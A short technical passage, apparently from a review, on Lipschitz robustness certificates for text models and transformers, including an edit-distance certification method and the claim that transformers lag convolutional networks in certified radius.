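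Even the bound of 10 gives a radius of only 0.003 for the same gap. Replacing one word with another can change its vector by an RMS length of up to 2, so this certificate doesn't cover a single changed word. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a different approach to text by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They measure changes to the input by the number of edits, bound each layer's constant with respect to this distance and certify a number of edits in a single run.

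*Lipschitz Thinking* states that, as of October 2026, no transformer is known to be certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and it describes Lipschitz transformers as better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt borrows its overall design from transformers but replaces attention with shifts.
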